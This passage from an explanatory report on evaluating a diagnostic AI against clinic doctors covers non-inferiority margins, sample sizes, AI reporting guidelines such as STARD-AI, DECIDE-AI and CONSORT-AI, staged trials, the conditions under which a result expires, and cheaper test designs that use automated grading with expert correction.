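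The margin largely determines how many cases a study needs. If the two sides are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right in 25% of cases, a 5-point margin requires about 780 paired cases and a 10-point margin about 200. Researchers short of money may be tempted to choose a wide margin and then announce that AI is "as good as" doctors.

Judging a margin requires working out what patients could lose. In the Swedish breast screening trial, the 20% margin would have allowed about 0.35 more interval cancers per 1,000 women. For the clinics, a margin of 5 percentage points could mean up to 50 more wrong diagnoses per 1,000 requests. The managers might accept that if replies came in a minute and doctors treated them as suggestions, but probably not if nobody checked them.

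A finding of "no significant difference" is much weaker than a finding of non-inferiority. A test with 20 cases will rarely detect a significant difference between a good diagnostician and a mediocre one.

### Test in stages

Past cases can't show what a doctor does with the AI's reply on a busy afternoon. Medicine has separate reporting guidelines for the stages between a laboratory test and a full trial:

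| Stage | What the clinics would do | Guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Compare both sides' diagnoses with the settled answer | STARD-AI |
| First live use | Let a few doctors use the replies, with close supervision | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised trial | Send each request at random to the AI or to a colleague | SPIRIT-AI for the plan, CONSORT-AI for the results |

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items in an older checklist, including items on how researchers handled their data and whether the AI treats groups of patients fairly. The *STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* also includes an item on whether the test is new or established, which comes close to covering its maturity.

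*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for the first small studies in which an AI's advice affects real patients. Of its 27 items, 17 are specific to AI. It emphasises safety and how people work with the system, and leaves the choice of study design open. The checklist, as quoted in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, also requires researchers to describe "the current standard practice", so readers at least learn what the AI would replace.

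*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to CONSORT, the usual checklist for reporting randomised trials. Researchers must give the version of the algorithm, explain how people interacted with it, and analyse its errors. They must also state which input data they accepted, so readers can see whether a trial left out the blurred photographs or incomplete notes that a clinic would have to deal with.

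*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* checked 65 trials published after the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline and found that the median trial reported 90% of the recommended items. However, trials often left out the algorithm version, the item that matters most for dating a result. Only 3 of the 52 journals involved endorsed or required the guideline.

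A trial could comply fully with CONSORT and still be unfair. The guidelines require a description of what each group received, and a trial that gave its control group poor tools could meet that requirement by describing them accurately. The description lets a careful reader see the mismatch, but the study's designers have to remove it.

Another problem is that users of something new are still learning, and surgery has methods for dealing with this. Vasey and colleagues compare early AI studies with the IDEAL framework, which divides surgical innovation into stages called idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. In the development and exploration stages, researchers refine the operation, track each surgeon's learning curve, and see how results vary between surgeons and patients before they run a large trial. The clinics could likewise plot how often doctors reach the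 right diagnosis each week after reading the AI's reply, and begin the randomised trial once the curve levels off.

Another way to deal with learning is an expertise-based trial, which randomly assigns each patient to a surgeon who specialises in one of two operations, and each surgeon performs only the familiar one. An ordinary trial may require the same surgeon to perform both, including one that the surgeon hardly knows. The clinics could similarly assign patients at random to doctors who use the AI every day or to doctors who prefer to ask colleagues. Nobody would have to give up a favourite tool, a requirement that caused difficulty in METR's second programming trial.

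The disadvantage is that the two groups of doctors may differ in other ways. If the keenest users of AI were already the best diagnosticians, their skill would look like an effect of the AI. The clinics can partly check for this by comparing how accurate the two groups were before the AI arrived.

*New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* reports that the experts behind DECIDE-AI had mixed opinions about updating an AI system during a study, because changes can make the results hard to interpret. A reasonable compromise is to allow and record changes during first live use, then freeze the system for the randomised trial, though dangerous faults would still have to be fixed.

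### Say when the result expires

The clinics' report should include the conditions under which its result no longer holds. *EnterpriseVal* likewise has researchers register triggers for a new evaluation when they write up the old one. For the clinics these could be:

- a fixed date, such as six months after the test
- any change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its scaffold
- a change in the patients, for example when a children's clinic joins the group
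- new tools for the doctors, which would make the human baseline out of date
- a fall in accuracy in routine checks

DECIDE-AI defines a version to include the supporting software and hardware as well as the algorithm, so a new scaffold around the same model counts as a new version. STREAM requires developers to say how performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use the model, and over 12 to 24 months if the model is openly released.

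Not every trigger calls for a new trial. If the clinics keep the test cases private, they can run a new version on them within a day. They should store the old answers from both sides and mix some in with the new ones for grading, so that more generous grading isn't mistaken for progress. If accuracy has held up and the replies look much the same to doctors, the earlier live results are probably still a good guide. A version that gives longer replies or asks the doctor questions needs at least another round of supervised use, because doctors may respond to it differently.

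Routine checks need to cover enough replies to detect a drop in accuracy. If the clinics review 50 replies a month and the AI's accuracy is 80%, chance alone can move the monthly figure by up to about 11 points in either direction. Fifty replies are enough to detect a collapse, but detecting a fall of 5 points will take many months of results.

### What is the cheapest useful version?

The full table has 780 cases and needs two human answers per case. At 15 minutes per answer, that takes 390 hours of doctors' time. The table produces 3,120 answers in total, and two experts have to grade each one.

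An automated grader can take over most of the marking. In the method that *EnterpriseVal* describes, the grader marks every answer and experts mark a random sample, and researchers use the sample to correct the total:

estimate = grader's average on all answers + average of (expert mark − grader's mark) in the sample

Suppose the grader passes 84% of the AI's answers, but in the sample its pass rate is 4 points higher than the experts'. The corrected score is 80%. This correction removes the grader's bias on average even if the grader is poor, though a poor grader or a small sample makes the result more uncertain. The researchers should calculate a separate correction for the doctors, because an AI grader may give higher marks to answers written the way an AI writes.

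The managers can save much more by testing only the AI with tools and the doctors with references, since their decision depends only on those two scores. The two conditions without help explain why one side wins, but the managers don't need that to decide. With 200 past cases and 20 doctors who diagnose ten patients each, the test takes 50 hours of doctors' time, or two and a half hours per doctor. Experts can grade all 400 answers themselves.

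Suppose the AI scores 80% and the doctors 75%, exactly one side is right in 25% of cases, and individual doctors' accuracy varies by about 10 points. The uncertainty range then runs from the AI being about 3 points behind to 13 points ahead. That rules out a loss of more than 5 points, so the AI passes, but it does not show that the AI is better. If the two sides had tied, the range would have reached 8 points behind and the AI would have failed. An AI that is clearly ahead can pass a test this small, but the result will often be inconclusive for one that is only as good as the doctors.

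The comparison supports a narrow claim: "In December 2026, on past cases from our clinics, this version with its tools was no more than 5 points less accurate than our doctors with their references." That is enough to justify a small supervised trial, but not a general claim about how AI compares with doctors.

Rapid model releases are less of an obstacle than they seem, because the doctors' answers, which are the expensive half of the test, remain useful until the doctors' tools or patients change. Each new model needs only a day of computing and a round of grading, a shortcut that isn't available in live trials.

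When few experts are available, a study has to make a narrower claim. With only three specialists, it can show that an AI did better than those three on the same cases, but it can't estimate how specialists in general would do.

When a human test isn't possible, for example because the task would be illegal or dangerous, STREAM requires developers to explain why and to offer another reference point, such as a score from a stronger model or a danger threshold set by a panel of experts. These reference points can help to judge a risk, but they don't support a claim that AI is better or worse than people.
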